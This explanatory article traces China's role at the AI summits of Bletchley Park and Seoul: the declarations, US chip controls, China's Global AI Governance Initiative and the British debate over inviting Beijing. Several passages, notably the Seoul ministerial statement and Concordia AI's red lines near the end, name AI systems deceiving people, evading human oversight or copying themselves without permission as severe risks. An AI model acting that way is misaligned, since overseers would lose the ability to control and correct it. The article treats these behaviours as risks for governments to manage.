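# China at the AI summits of Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, 2023 to 2025

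## The summit series and China at Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first in a series of international meetings on the risks and governance of artificial intelligence, followed by summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. China sent representatives to the first three. It joined the governments' declaration at Bletchley Park, did not join the government texts at Seoul, and signed the Paris statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Politicians and analysts in London and Washington disagreed about whether China belonged at these meetings.

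The Bletchley Park summit was about "frontier AI". The British government's discussion paper of 25 October 2023, as quoted by the law firm White & Case, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The systems that fit this definition change as models improve. In late 2023 the term meant the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and whatever the leading companies would build next.

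In September 2023 the UK Government said it was calling the summit because it wanted "rapid national and international action" on this class of model. It set five objectives, which it repeated in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Participants were to reach a shared understanding of the risks, agree a process for international collaboration, work out what individual organisations should do, find areas for joint safety research, and show what AI could do for good. National standing was also a consideration. A week after the summit, the technology minister, Paul Scully, told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the event had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety".

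The texts that governments agreed at the three summits are political declarations, not treaties. A treaty creates obligations under international law, normally has to be ratified, and makes a state that breaks it answerable to the other parties. A political declaration records what governments say they intend, and a government that ignores one may damage its reputation but breaks no law. Declarations are therefore quick to agree and easy to join. A signature on one is better evidence of how a government wants to be seen than of what it will do.

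### The chip controls and the Global AI Governance Initiative

Two weeks before the summit, on 17 October 2023, the US Department of Commerce tightened its controls on exports of computing hardware to China. Training frontier models requires large numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia was the main supplier. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, writes that the new rules updated controls from a year earlier and stopped the sale and resale to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They covered Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023), and put heavy pressure on Chinese developers, many of whom relied on Nvidia. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

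The next day Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of its positions on how the world should govern AI. He did so, as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) records, in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the United Nations then passed the text to the Secretary-General, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The most comprehensive document that China had yet issued on international AI governance, in the judgement of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, it was barely two weeks old when the delegates met at Bletchley Park. (Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety,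 was itself a guest at the summit.)

Some of the Initiative could have appeared in any Western policy paper of the time. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the official English text, calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to make their systems more explainable and predictable. It proposes a system of testing and assessment "based on AI risk levels", so that regulators would treat riskier systems more strictly. It also calls for countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.

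The rest concerns who can have AI and who makes the rules. China holds that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to build and use AI, and that developers should make AI technologies open source. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It calls for developing countries to have more representation and a larger voice, and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. Concordia AI found it unclear what sort of institution China had in mind, but expected China to press for a strong presence of developing countries in any such body.

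The text's lines on supply chains and coercive measures are most naturally read as a response to the original chip controls, which had been in force for a year. The rules of 17 October can hardly have prompted the text, because Xi presented it the following morning.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who was a computer scientist by training and a former president of Zhejiang University. His presence was a first for Western efforts to manage AI safety, as Reuters noted in a report carried by the South China Morning Post, *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). He spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November, sharing the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had issued the chip rules, and Michelle Donelan, the British secretary of state for science, innovation and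 technology.

Several news organisations quoted or summarised the speech. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) has the longest quotations, and Gale and Xing (2023) covered the speech for the state-owned China Daily in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*. The reported passages closely match the Initiative.

| Point in Wu's speech | Reported by | Matching passage in the Initiative |
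|---|---|---|
| AI should be people-centred, "on the condition of ensuring social security" | RTHK | The same clause, with "premise" in place of "condition" |
| A "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | RTHK | The same words |
| AI should always remain "under human control" | RTHK | The same words |
| AI technology should itself help to prevent risks | RTHK | Nearly the same words |
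| All nations have the right to develop and use AI | Henshall | "Equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries |
| A defence of the open release of AI models | Henshall | AI technologies available "under open-source terms" |
| The Global South should have more say in AI governance | Gale and Xing | More "representation and voice" for developing countries |
| An "international mechanism" with broad participation | NBC DFW | Discussions within the UN on an international institution |

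Wu was presenting an existing document. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, similarly reports that the delegation "promoted" the Initiative at Bletchley Park and took part in the discussions on AI safety. China had called for human control of AI before its delegation left Beijing, so the call that made the headlines was not a concession to the hosts. Wu added an offer to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides". He also appears to have omitted the harshest material. None of these reports mentions him repeating the attack on exclusive groups or on coercive measures, or tying the "international mechanism" to the United Nations.

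Bill Drexel, an associate fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought two lines in the speech were aimed at the United States. One was the defence of open release, which means publishing a model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Drexel told Henshall that China benefits from open release, while some people in the West had begun to back away from it for fear that others would misuse the most powerful models. The other was the statement that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which he took as an allusion to the chip controls.

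Drexel is probably right about the second line, since the Initiative claims equal rights in the same paragraph in which it objects to unilateral coercive measures. His reading of the first is less certain. Both lines came from a text that Xi had launched before an audience of developing countries, which would find free models and a right to technology attractive regardless of relations between China and the United States. Wu could have been addressing both Raimondo and the governments of those countries, several of which, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, had delegations at the summit.

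### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

On the same day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The published text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of "countries represented" and has no signatures, though officials and newspapers have generally written that the parties "signed" it. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

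The governments first discuss the opportunities of AI and familiar concerns such as fairness, privacy and bias. They then turn to frontier AI, which they define much as the British discussion paper had, but they add narrow systems whose capabilities could cause comparable harm. They warn that people might misuse the models on purpose, or that developers might lose control of them because the models do not do what humans intend. The governments say the problem is partly that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that amplify disinformation. The document's strongest sentence refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

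That sentence went further than China's own Initiative, which refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" from AI but does not use the word "catastrophic". It is the most substantive part of what China agreed to at Bletchley Park, because the Chinese government publicly accepted the description of the problem on which Britain had built the summit.

The undertakings are much softer. The governments set themselves an agenda with two parts:

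- to identify the AI safety risks that concern all of them and to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks;
- to develop "respective risk-based policies", collaborating "as appropriate" while recognising that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws.

They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, continue an inclusive dialogue and meet again in 2024. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The Declaration does not require governments to test models, report anything or restrain companies. Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy officer of the Indian technology company Wipro, welcomed the Declaration but told CNBC that she hoped to see "real teeth" by the Korean summit.

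China gave up little by joining the Declaration, but it also got little of its own agenda into the text. The Declaration expresses support for addressing the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI capacity, themes that China shared with others. It has nothing on an equal right to develop AI, open-source release, export controls or a UN governing body. The British chair did list China's Global AI Governance Initiative in his separate summary, alongside projects from other countries and regions, including a South Korean proposal and the African Union's planned AI strategy.

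Reuters reported before the summit that Chinese foreign ministry officials would travel with Wu. China's presence also went beyond its government. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees, includes the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent alongside Western developers, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI under academia and civil society. It does not include Baidu, whose Ernie Bot was the best-known Chinese counterpart to ChatGPT.

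### The second day

Accounts of Thursday 2 November conflict. The official programme, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed two parallel tracks for that day. In one, the leaders' session, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts". In the other, Donelan would bring together her "international counterparts to agree next steps".

Most of what the public knows about Wu's movements comes from Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). On the Wednesday, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV that "like-minded countries" would work together at some sessions and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". On the Thursday, Sunak chaired a meeting of what the British government called "like-minded senior representatives", including the US vice president and the president of the European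 Commission. Britain did not list China as a participant. Wu was absent from the official handshakes, the group photograph and every other public event that day. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded, he did not answer directly, but said he had got the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

On Friday, the Chinese science ministry told Reuters that Wu had been there after all and had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday. It referred questions about why he had not appeared in public to the British. A British government spokesperson declined to comment on the participation of individual countries.

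Reuters described the meeting as a "top-level ministerial meeting", although its headline put China in the leaders' meeting. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also places Wu at "the closed-door government leaders' meetings", and adds that nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. If this is correct, Britain admitted China to the summit's most exclusive meetings and concealed it.

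The two-track programme allows a more mundane explanation. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of notes on the second day's roundtables, Donelan chaired one on next steps, she and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired another, and Dowden chaired a third. Participants in the first discussed a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead, and the need for countries to nominate experts to its advisory panel. Every country at the summit had welcomed that report, so China had an obvious reason to be present. If Wu sat with the other ministers while Sunak met the leaders elsewhere, then his ministry's statement and the British list were both true. This is an inference, as none of these documents names the people in each room, and the academics' account contradicts it. Wu may also have had other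 business at Bletchley Park that day, since Xinhua had announced that the delegation would hold bilateral talks.

The dispute matters because the leaders' session produced the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement in which ten countries and the European Union agreed with ten companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the French firm Mistral AI, but not Alibaba or Tencent.

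Until then developers had tested their own models. Under the plan, governments would ensure that outsiders also tested them, before and after release, for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society at large. The governments planned to invest in public bodies for this work, exchange staff, develop shared methods and, when safe, share results with other countries where a model would be deployed. As its own contribution, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models and researching their risks. In the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak argued that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". The statement was no more binding than the Declaration and mostly described what governments "plan" to do. It was much more specific than the Declaration,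 and China was not party to it.

Nobody has given an official reason why China did not agree to the testing proposal, and the Chinese ministry declined to give Reuters one. Dowden's remark is the only explanation on the record from a named official, but he made it a day earlier, about attendance at sessions, and hedged it with "might". Reuters also reported speculation that Britain may have wanted to present a united front, which would have been awkward with a guest who did not back the agreement, and that protocol may have kept Wu out of view because he was junior to the others present. Both suggestions address Wu's absence from the photograph rather than China's lack of support for the testing plan.

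It is unclear whether China refused to join the statement. Reuters assumed in its question to the ministry that China had been asked. But the statement names the governments whose leaders or representatives met in Sunak's session, and if Wu was in another room, China is missing from it because China was not on the session's guest list. Seventeen other countries that had joined the Declaration the day before, including India, Brazil, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, are also absent from the statement, and nobody has suggested that they all turned it down.

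Opposition to testing itself is an unlikely motive, because Wu had called for a testing system in the plenary the previous morning. If there was an obstacle, it was more probably the question of which governments would work together. The governments in the statement planned to work with others that had "aligned interests" on tests related to national security. Two weeks after the new chip controls, neither the United States nor China seems likely to have described the other that way.

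## The arguments in London and Washington over inviting China

When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, Downing Street said only that "like-minded" countries would attend, which seemed to rule China out. Senior MPs in his own party wanted him to invite it. *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) quoted Tobias Ellwood, chair of the Commons defence committee, as saying China "absolutely" should be there. Ellwood compared AI to nuclear power and thought the dangers would grow without "total buy-in from the start". Alicia Kearns, chair of the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to learn more about China's capabilities and "seek to agree global standards". In August, Politico reported that Beijing was likely to be invited.

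On 19 September 2023 James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed that Britain had invited China to the Bletchley Park summit. Britons had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. He denied the allegations, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025, but at the time some Conservative backbenchers wanted Sunak to classify China formally as a "threat", HuffPost UK reported. Cleverly said the government could not "keep the UK public safe from the risks of AI" if it excluded a leading AI nation. The same day, an MP asked the science department what assessment it had made of the invitation's effect on national security. The department's answer four weeks later, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), repeated Cleverly's sentence, called the invitation a matter of national interest and described no assessment.

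Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October, six days before the summit. The same day, Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, urged him to withdraw it. China had accepted by then, but Dowden told the BBC that ministers would "wait to see everyone who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was keeping open the option of a late withdrawal because of the new American chip controls.

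### The case for inviting China

Ministers argued mainly that the risks of AI cross borders. If someone used a Chinese model to make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, the victims could live anywhere, so safety rules that covered only Western developers would leave Britain exposed. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told City A.M. that the world could not have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everybody else. He also said Britain would talk to China about safety but would share innovation only with allies.

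That limit is hard to keep because research on how to test or control a model can also help people build a better one. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, supports engagement and calls the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct", but he wants Britain to check that technical exchanges on safety do not enhance China's capabilities. Two days of roundtables carried much less of that risk than joint testing would have.

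The other main argument for inviting China was its importance in AI. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted that this "might not have been the easy thing to do". Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University who studies China's technological capabilities, told Henshall that China and the United States were the two major developers of frontier models. But he said China's Ernie Bot lagged behind ChatGPT, which sometimes did better even when users wrote in Chinese.

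Darren Jones, the opposition Labour MP who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, also thought China "ought to be" at Bletchley Park. According to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones*, he proposed a standing "club of the most advanced AI nations", modelled on the G7 and including China, and said agreement on it was the minimum that would count as success. He conceded that, with China included, its tension with the United States would keep military uses of AI off the agenda. He also doubted that the Americans would accept an international regulator with power over their companies, especially when they feared that China would do as it liked.

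After Sunak's announcement, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, held a small expert workshop. Garfinkel and Heim reported in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that several participants thought the summit might be the only opportunity to bring China into productive talks. These participants thought that the OECD, the G7 and meetings convened by the United States would probably leave China out, and that the United Nations might be too slow. They also thought China would be readier to adopt international rules it had helped to write, and that its policy on advanced AI was still unsettled enough for outsiders to influence. They considered it a poor alternative to exclude China and hope that chip controls would keep it from building dangerous models, since the controls would probably only delay it.

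Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, addressed the objection that the rivals were too hostile to cooperate by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons despite their poor relations. The treaty shows that enemies can cooperate where both gain. But it allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and required the others to forgo them, so the superpowers were mostly restricting third parties. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China had rejected a similar division between countries in AI.

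The best evidence of China's attitude before the summit comes from Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the event, who spent part of the preparations in Beijing. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview from early 2024, he said the talks there with companies and the government were more like "pushing on an open door" than his team had expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, his hosts talked about AI systems that copy themselves and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford found their list of risks extremely similar to those he knew from Western online forums about AI risk.

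Clifford did not know to what extent Chinese researchers had developed these worries themselves or absorbed them from Western writing. Either way, a common vocabulary makes a joint text easier to draft. It is weaker evidence of the Chinese government's priorities, because he heard the presentation from researchers. He had also helped to organise the summit and had an interest in its reputation.

### The case for leaving China out

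City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quoted much of Truss's letter to Sunak. She was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". She wrote that Beijing had a fundamentally different attitude to AI and saw it as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She reminded him that in 2020 Dowden had decided to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, and thought the same reasoning should have ruled out inviting China. She also expected China to ignore whatever it agreed to at Bletchley Park, given its "cavalier attitude to international law".

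Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, put more weight on how the invitation would look. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quoted him as saying that engagement "only makes us look weak" and that the government's stance "smells of appeasement". PoliticsHome reported that other Conservative critics accused ministers of "failing to think long term" about the threat from China. Critics could cite official warnings about China. Chatham House pointed out that the government's own 2023 foreign policy review had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and that the heads of the British and American security services had appeared together in 2022 to warn about China's growing technical capabilities.

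Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, disagreed with other hawks and thought the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted the risk that China would see what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before talks had started.

The comparison with Huawei is the weakest part of Truss's letter, because Huawei's equipment would have stayed in British infrastructure for years, whereas a delegate at a roundtable learns only what is said there. Her point about surveillance is stronger. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China was doing cutting-edge research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, perhaps contrary to values it had endorsed in international agreements. A government that uses AI in this way may sincerely want to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons and still disagree with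 other governments about what counts as "safe".

Bradford (2023), a law professor at Columbia University, argued in September that a global approach to AI would have limited impact without China, but that the summit could not address governments' use of AI to watch their own citizens if China attended. As she predicted, the Bletchley Declaration does not mention state surveillance, though it does mention human rights and privacy. China's presence may not be the reason, since Britain had chosen frontier AI as the subject and most surveillance tools are narrower systems.

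One complaint in Washington was about how China negotiates. Drexel told Henshall that American diplomats try to keep common problems, such as climate change, space debris and biological risks, separate from the general rivalry. He said that, in their perception, China "chronically subordinates" these problems to its manoeuvring against the United States.

The two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, only partly support Drexel's argument. PBS reported that the Americans raised China's "misuse of AI" while the Chinese protested against "restrictions and pressure". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that normally handle technical negotiations on AI. Beijing did tie AI safety to the wider relationship,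 as Drexel's diplomats would have expected, but it seems to have done so partly to steady relations with Washington, and the Americans also made the rivalry part of the talks.

### Admitting China to part of the summit

Dowden defended the invitation while leaving room to limit China's role. In September he told the Financial Times that "meaningful multilateralism" required engaging with China, but that he was "totally clear" about the implications for national security. The government was still "working through" what part China would play. By late October, Forrest and Devlin were reporting that Chinese officials would attend only the first day and that the second was for like-minded countries.

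Garfinkel and Heim had set out the reasons for such a compromise. China's presence might make other governments and organisations less keen to take part, increase disagreement, and stop participants from discussing some subjects freely. Smaller side meetings would reduce these problems but not remove them. The compromise might also offend China. The state-owned newspaper China Daily objected even before Cleverly confirmed the invitation. Its editorial *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) blamed "anti-China forces" in London for souring relations, but Beijing still sent its vice minister.

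Clifford explained the final arrangement to MPs six days after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said that on the second day China "participated fully" in Donelan's ministerial meeting, while Sunak's session on testing was for like-minded countries only. This supports the simpler account of Wu's movements that day, and a British government photograph dated 2 November shows him meeting Donelan. Clifford denied that China had refused to back the testing statement, saying the organisers had decided early on that it would never be appropriate to discuss it with China. He also denied that the plan had changed, which is hard to reconcile with the newspaper reports that China would attend for only one day.

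Clifford's main reason was "jurisdictional". Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, he said, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so neither side needed the other to test its models. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the committee, replied that this could change. The argument was also already incomplete, because developers cannot control where people use an openly released model, and Wu had defended open release at Bletchley Park. Clifford's other reason, which is more convincing, was that the tests were intrusive and touched on national security, and Britain had no history of security cooperation with China to build on.

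In the ChinaTalk interview he described the whole summit as having two layers of agreement. One was global, and the organisers had said from the start that it would be thin. Within it, the Western countries built another among themselves, which was "quite thick and getting thicker".

### Reservations in Washington and Brussels

Politico reported that American and EU officials would have preferred China to stay away. The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy, said the United States was "fine" with the invitation. These accounts are compatible, since the United States could have preferred China's absence and still left the decision to Britain as host. Any reservations did not stop Washington from sending both Vice President Kamala Harris and Raimondo.

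No named member of Congress appears to have objected publicly to the invitation. The closest Congress came to intervening was a letter that Markey and Jacobs (2023) and 21 other Democrats wrote to Harris on 31 October. Without mentioning China, they asked her to keep democratic values and "freedom from unnecessary surveillance" central to the discussions, and to raise the effects of algorithms on housing, credit and criminal justice.

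The American analysts whom Henshall interviewed focused more on whether the summits mattered, given US chip controls, than on who was invited. Drexel said that the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China" over AI, and that anyone who thought Bletchley Park had brought the two countries together was overlooking the larger conflict. Trager thought many in the US government hoped that export restrictions would be enough to govern AI, and saw "real reasons to question that". He did not expect the summits to replace other channels, but thought they could complement the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing.

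### Did the Declaration add anything?

On the summit's last day, Sunak recalled in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought agreement with it impossible. "Both were wrong," he said. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records Donelan telling the Commons a week later that sceptics had predicted China would not come, would not sign and would not agree to continue collaborating, and that it had done all three. Neither answered Truss's prediction that China would not keep to what it agreed, because signing an agreement does not show that a country will keep to it.

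A harsher judgement was that China had agreed to nothing of value. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the Declaration a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". It said, correctly, that the Declaration's only commitment was a resolve to work together. It also argued that the Declaration was no advance on the OECD's AI principles or on the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted in 2021. That comparison is a little unfair, because China does not belong to the OECD and the United States was outside UNESCO in 2021. Both earlier texts also predate ChatGPT, whereas the Declaration deals with catastrophic harm from the models that followed.

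Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, put a similar point to Clifford. He argued that it is easy to get governments to say a new technology is important, and that the harder task of agreeing limits would fall to whoever tried next. Clifford conceded this, but said the Declaration had established a norm at a time when China would accept one. In late 2023, he said, China felt "very behind" and the export controls seemed to be working. Within months Huawei's chips had improved and Chinese confidence had recovered, and he was unsure that even the Declaration would have been possible by May 2024. He thought a written agreement from that period might help in a less certain one. He called the result "small, but it's important", and added that the summit had encouraged unofficial dialogue between experts.

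A weakness of this defence is that if China joined because it felt weak, it has less reason to honour the text once it feels strong. In that case, a written norm is useful only if governments keep citing it and build something more specific on it.

### Three cruxes

Much of the disagreement depends on whether China would accept specific commitments. It would prove that it does by agreeing to a text with tests, thresholds or deadlines, but the Bletchley Park summit could not show whether it would, because Britain reserved the most specific proposal for its allies. Clifford told MPs that China's domestic AI rules were already much stricter than Western ones, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict its models tightly. He thought China was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime, though the standards might converge. Drexel thought Beijing might want strict international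 measures if it concluded that the chip controls had left it unable to match American progress, since it could then use safety rules to slow the Americans down.

Another question is whether China's presence weakens what allies can agree. Clifford acknowledged that "we obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". But when the committee asked which points had been hardest, he named the open release of models, how broadly to define safety, and the position of countries with no leading AI companies. China had views on the first and last of these, but many other countries did too. A text agreed by 28 countries would therefore probably have been vague even without China. The allies also agreed their statement on testing the next day, which suggests that a separate session can avoid most of the problem. A fairer test is whether governments write more specific texts when China is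 absent.

Truss and Clifford disagree most about whether signing a declaration changes conduct. She expected China to break its word, while he told MPs that the Declaration created no "formal obligations", so China had little to break. Singer offers the best evidence of an effect. He writes that by October 2024 Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley, senior officials had called for measures against loss of human control, and a Communist Party plan had linked AI safety to national security. However, Xi had called for human control of AI two weeks before the summit, and Singer's examples are statements and plans. Showing that the summits changed China's conduct would require a Chinese safety test, law or company practice that would not have been adopted without them.

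## Seoul, May 2024: China attends but does not sign

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller than the Bletchley Park summit, and China played a smaller part. On the 21st, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video link. According to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024), they invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, and the heads of international organisations, but not China. On the 22nd, Donelan and Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister, chaired a ministers' session in Seoul, which China attended.

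In the Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, a South Korean official explained why the hosts had left China out of the leaders' session, saying the discussion of invitations had been "mainly among those who attended last year's summit". China had attended the 2023 summit, so the explanation makes sense only if the official meant Sunak's session for like-minded countries. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes the arrangement as a repeat of Bletchley Park, with China invited "to only the ministerial meeting".

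It is not publicly known who represented the Chinese government. By 20 May Beijing had confirmed that a "ranking official" would attend, according to the Korea Times, which did not name the official. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, includes China among twenty governments but names no delegates. It also includes three Chinese organisations: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent.

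### What the governments agreed

The summit produced three government texts and one set of company promises.

| Text | Date | Agreed by | Main subject | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals | Not invited to the session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May | The same | Cooperation between AI safety institutes | Not invited to the session |
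| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds | One company, Zhipu AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Thresholds for severe risk, testing guidelines | Attended but did not join |

The ten countries in the Seoul Declaration are the same ten that backed the safety testing statement at Bletchley Park. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the leaders promised to promote "democratic values" and supported a code of conduct for AI developers that came out of the G7. In the annex they discussed sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together. They also said they aimed to develop an international network for this work.

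Britain and the United States already had AI safety institutes, and CSIS noted that Japan, South Korea and Canada had now announced their own. Table.Media's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that Raimondo said she would bring the institutes together in the San Francisco area later that year, but China had no national institute to send.

The ministers were more specific about danger than the leaders had been. They said a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it helped non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and they wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also planned to write testing guidelines together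 and share evaluation data "as appropriate", and they accepted a role in promoting outside evaluation of high-risk models developed in their own countries.

The Bletchley Declaration did not specify which model capabilities should worry governments, or set a date for working that out. In Seoul, ministers agreed to look for such thresholds, which would give laboratories something specific to test, but they did not set any. Like the declaration, the Seoul text was non-binding.

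China is not listed as a signatory in the ministerial statement itself or in the UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported on the day that China was present at the meetings but "not part of the agreements". Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives "signed ministerial and business statements", which is wrong about the ministerial statement. The foundation may have confused the Chinese government with Chinese companies.

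Of the twenty governments on the list of participants, China is the only one that did not join the Ministerial Statement. Eight countries not on the list, including Chile and Kenya, also joined. The guest list therefore cannot explain China's absence, though it could explain why China was missing from the testing statement at Bletchley Park.

### Possible reasons

Beijing does not appear to have given a public reason for not signing, so any explanation is an inference. The British press release mentions only that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that Britain looked forward to more.

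China may have objected to how specific the text was. Four months later, at a separate summit on military AI, also in Seoul, it declined to endorse another document. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that this document was more concrete than the "modest" call to action China had endorsed at the previous meeting, in The Hague. The two decisions look very similar, but governments have more reason to be guarded about weapons than about commercial models.

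China may also have objected to who had set the agenda. The ministers wrote that they were building on the priorities discussed on the first day, when China was absent. Beijing had already complained of "exclusive groups" in its Global AI Governance Initiative and said it preferred to work through the United Nations. It was evidently willing to support an American text on AI there, since it co-sponsored a US resolution on safe AI in the General Assembly in March 2024. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), that resolution covered testing and evaluation.

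Clifford's explanation, that China had recovered its confidence since the autumn, would also fit, but he was talking about the general climate rather than this decision.

A dislike of testing is a less likely reason for China's decision not to sign. According to Concordia AI, developers of public chatbots in China must register them and give regulators access before release. Regulators had registered 302 AI systems by the end of 2024. These checks mostly cover political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would let other governments help decide which capabilities are dangerous.

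### Zhipu AI and the company commitments

Chinese organisations outside the government were more forthcoming. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, spoke at the ministers' session and asked for more than the ministers agreed to. In his remarks, which Concordia AI published, he called for international "red lines", a testing network covering every major centre of frontier AI development, and agreed responses for when a model crossed a threshold. He cited five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had drawn up in Beijing that March. Three of them, on self-replication, deception and help with weapons, closely match risks in the Ministerial Statement. Tse did not speak for the Chinese government, but his speech is strong evidence that the ideas in the statement were familiar to Chinese experts.

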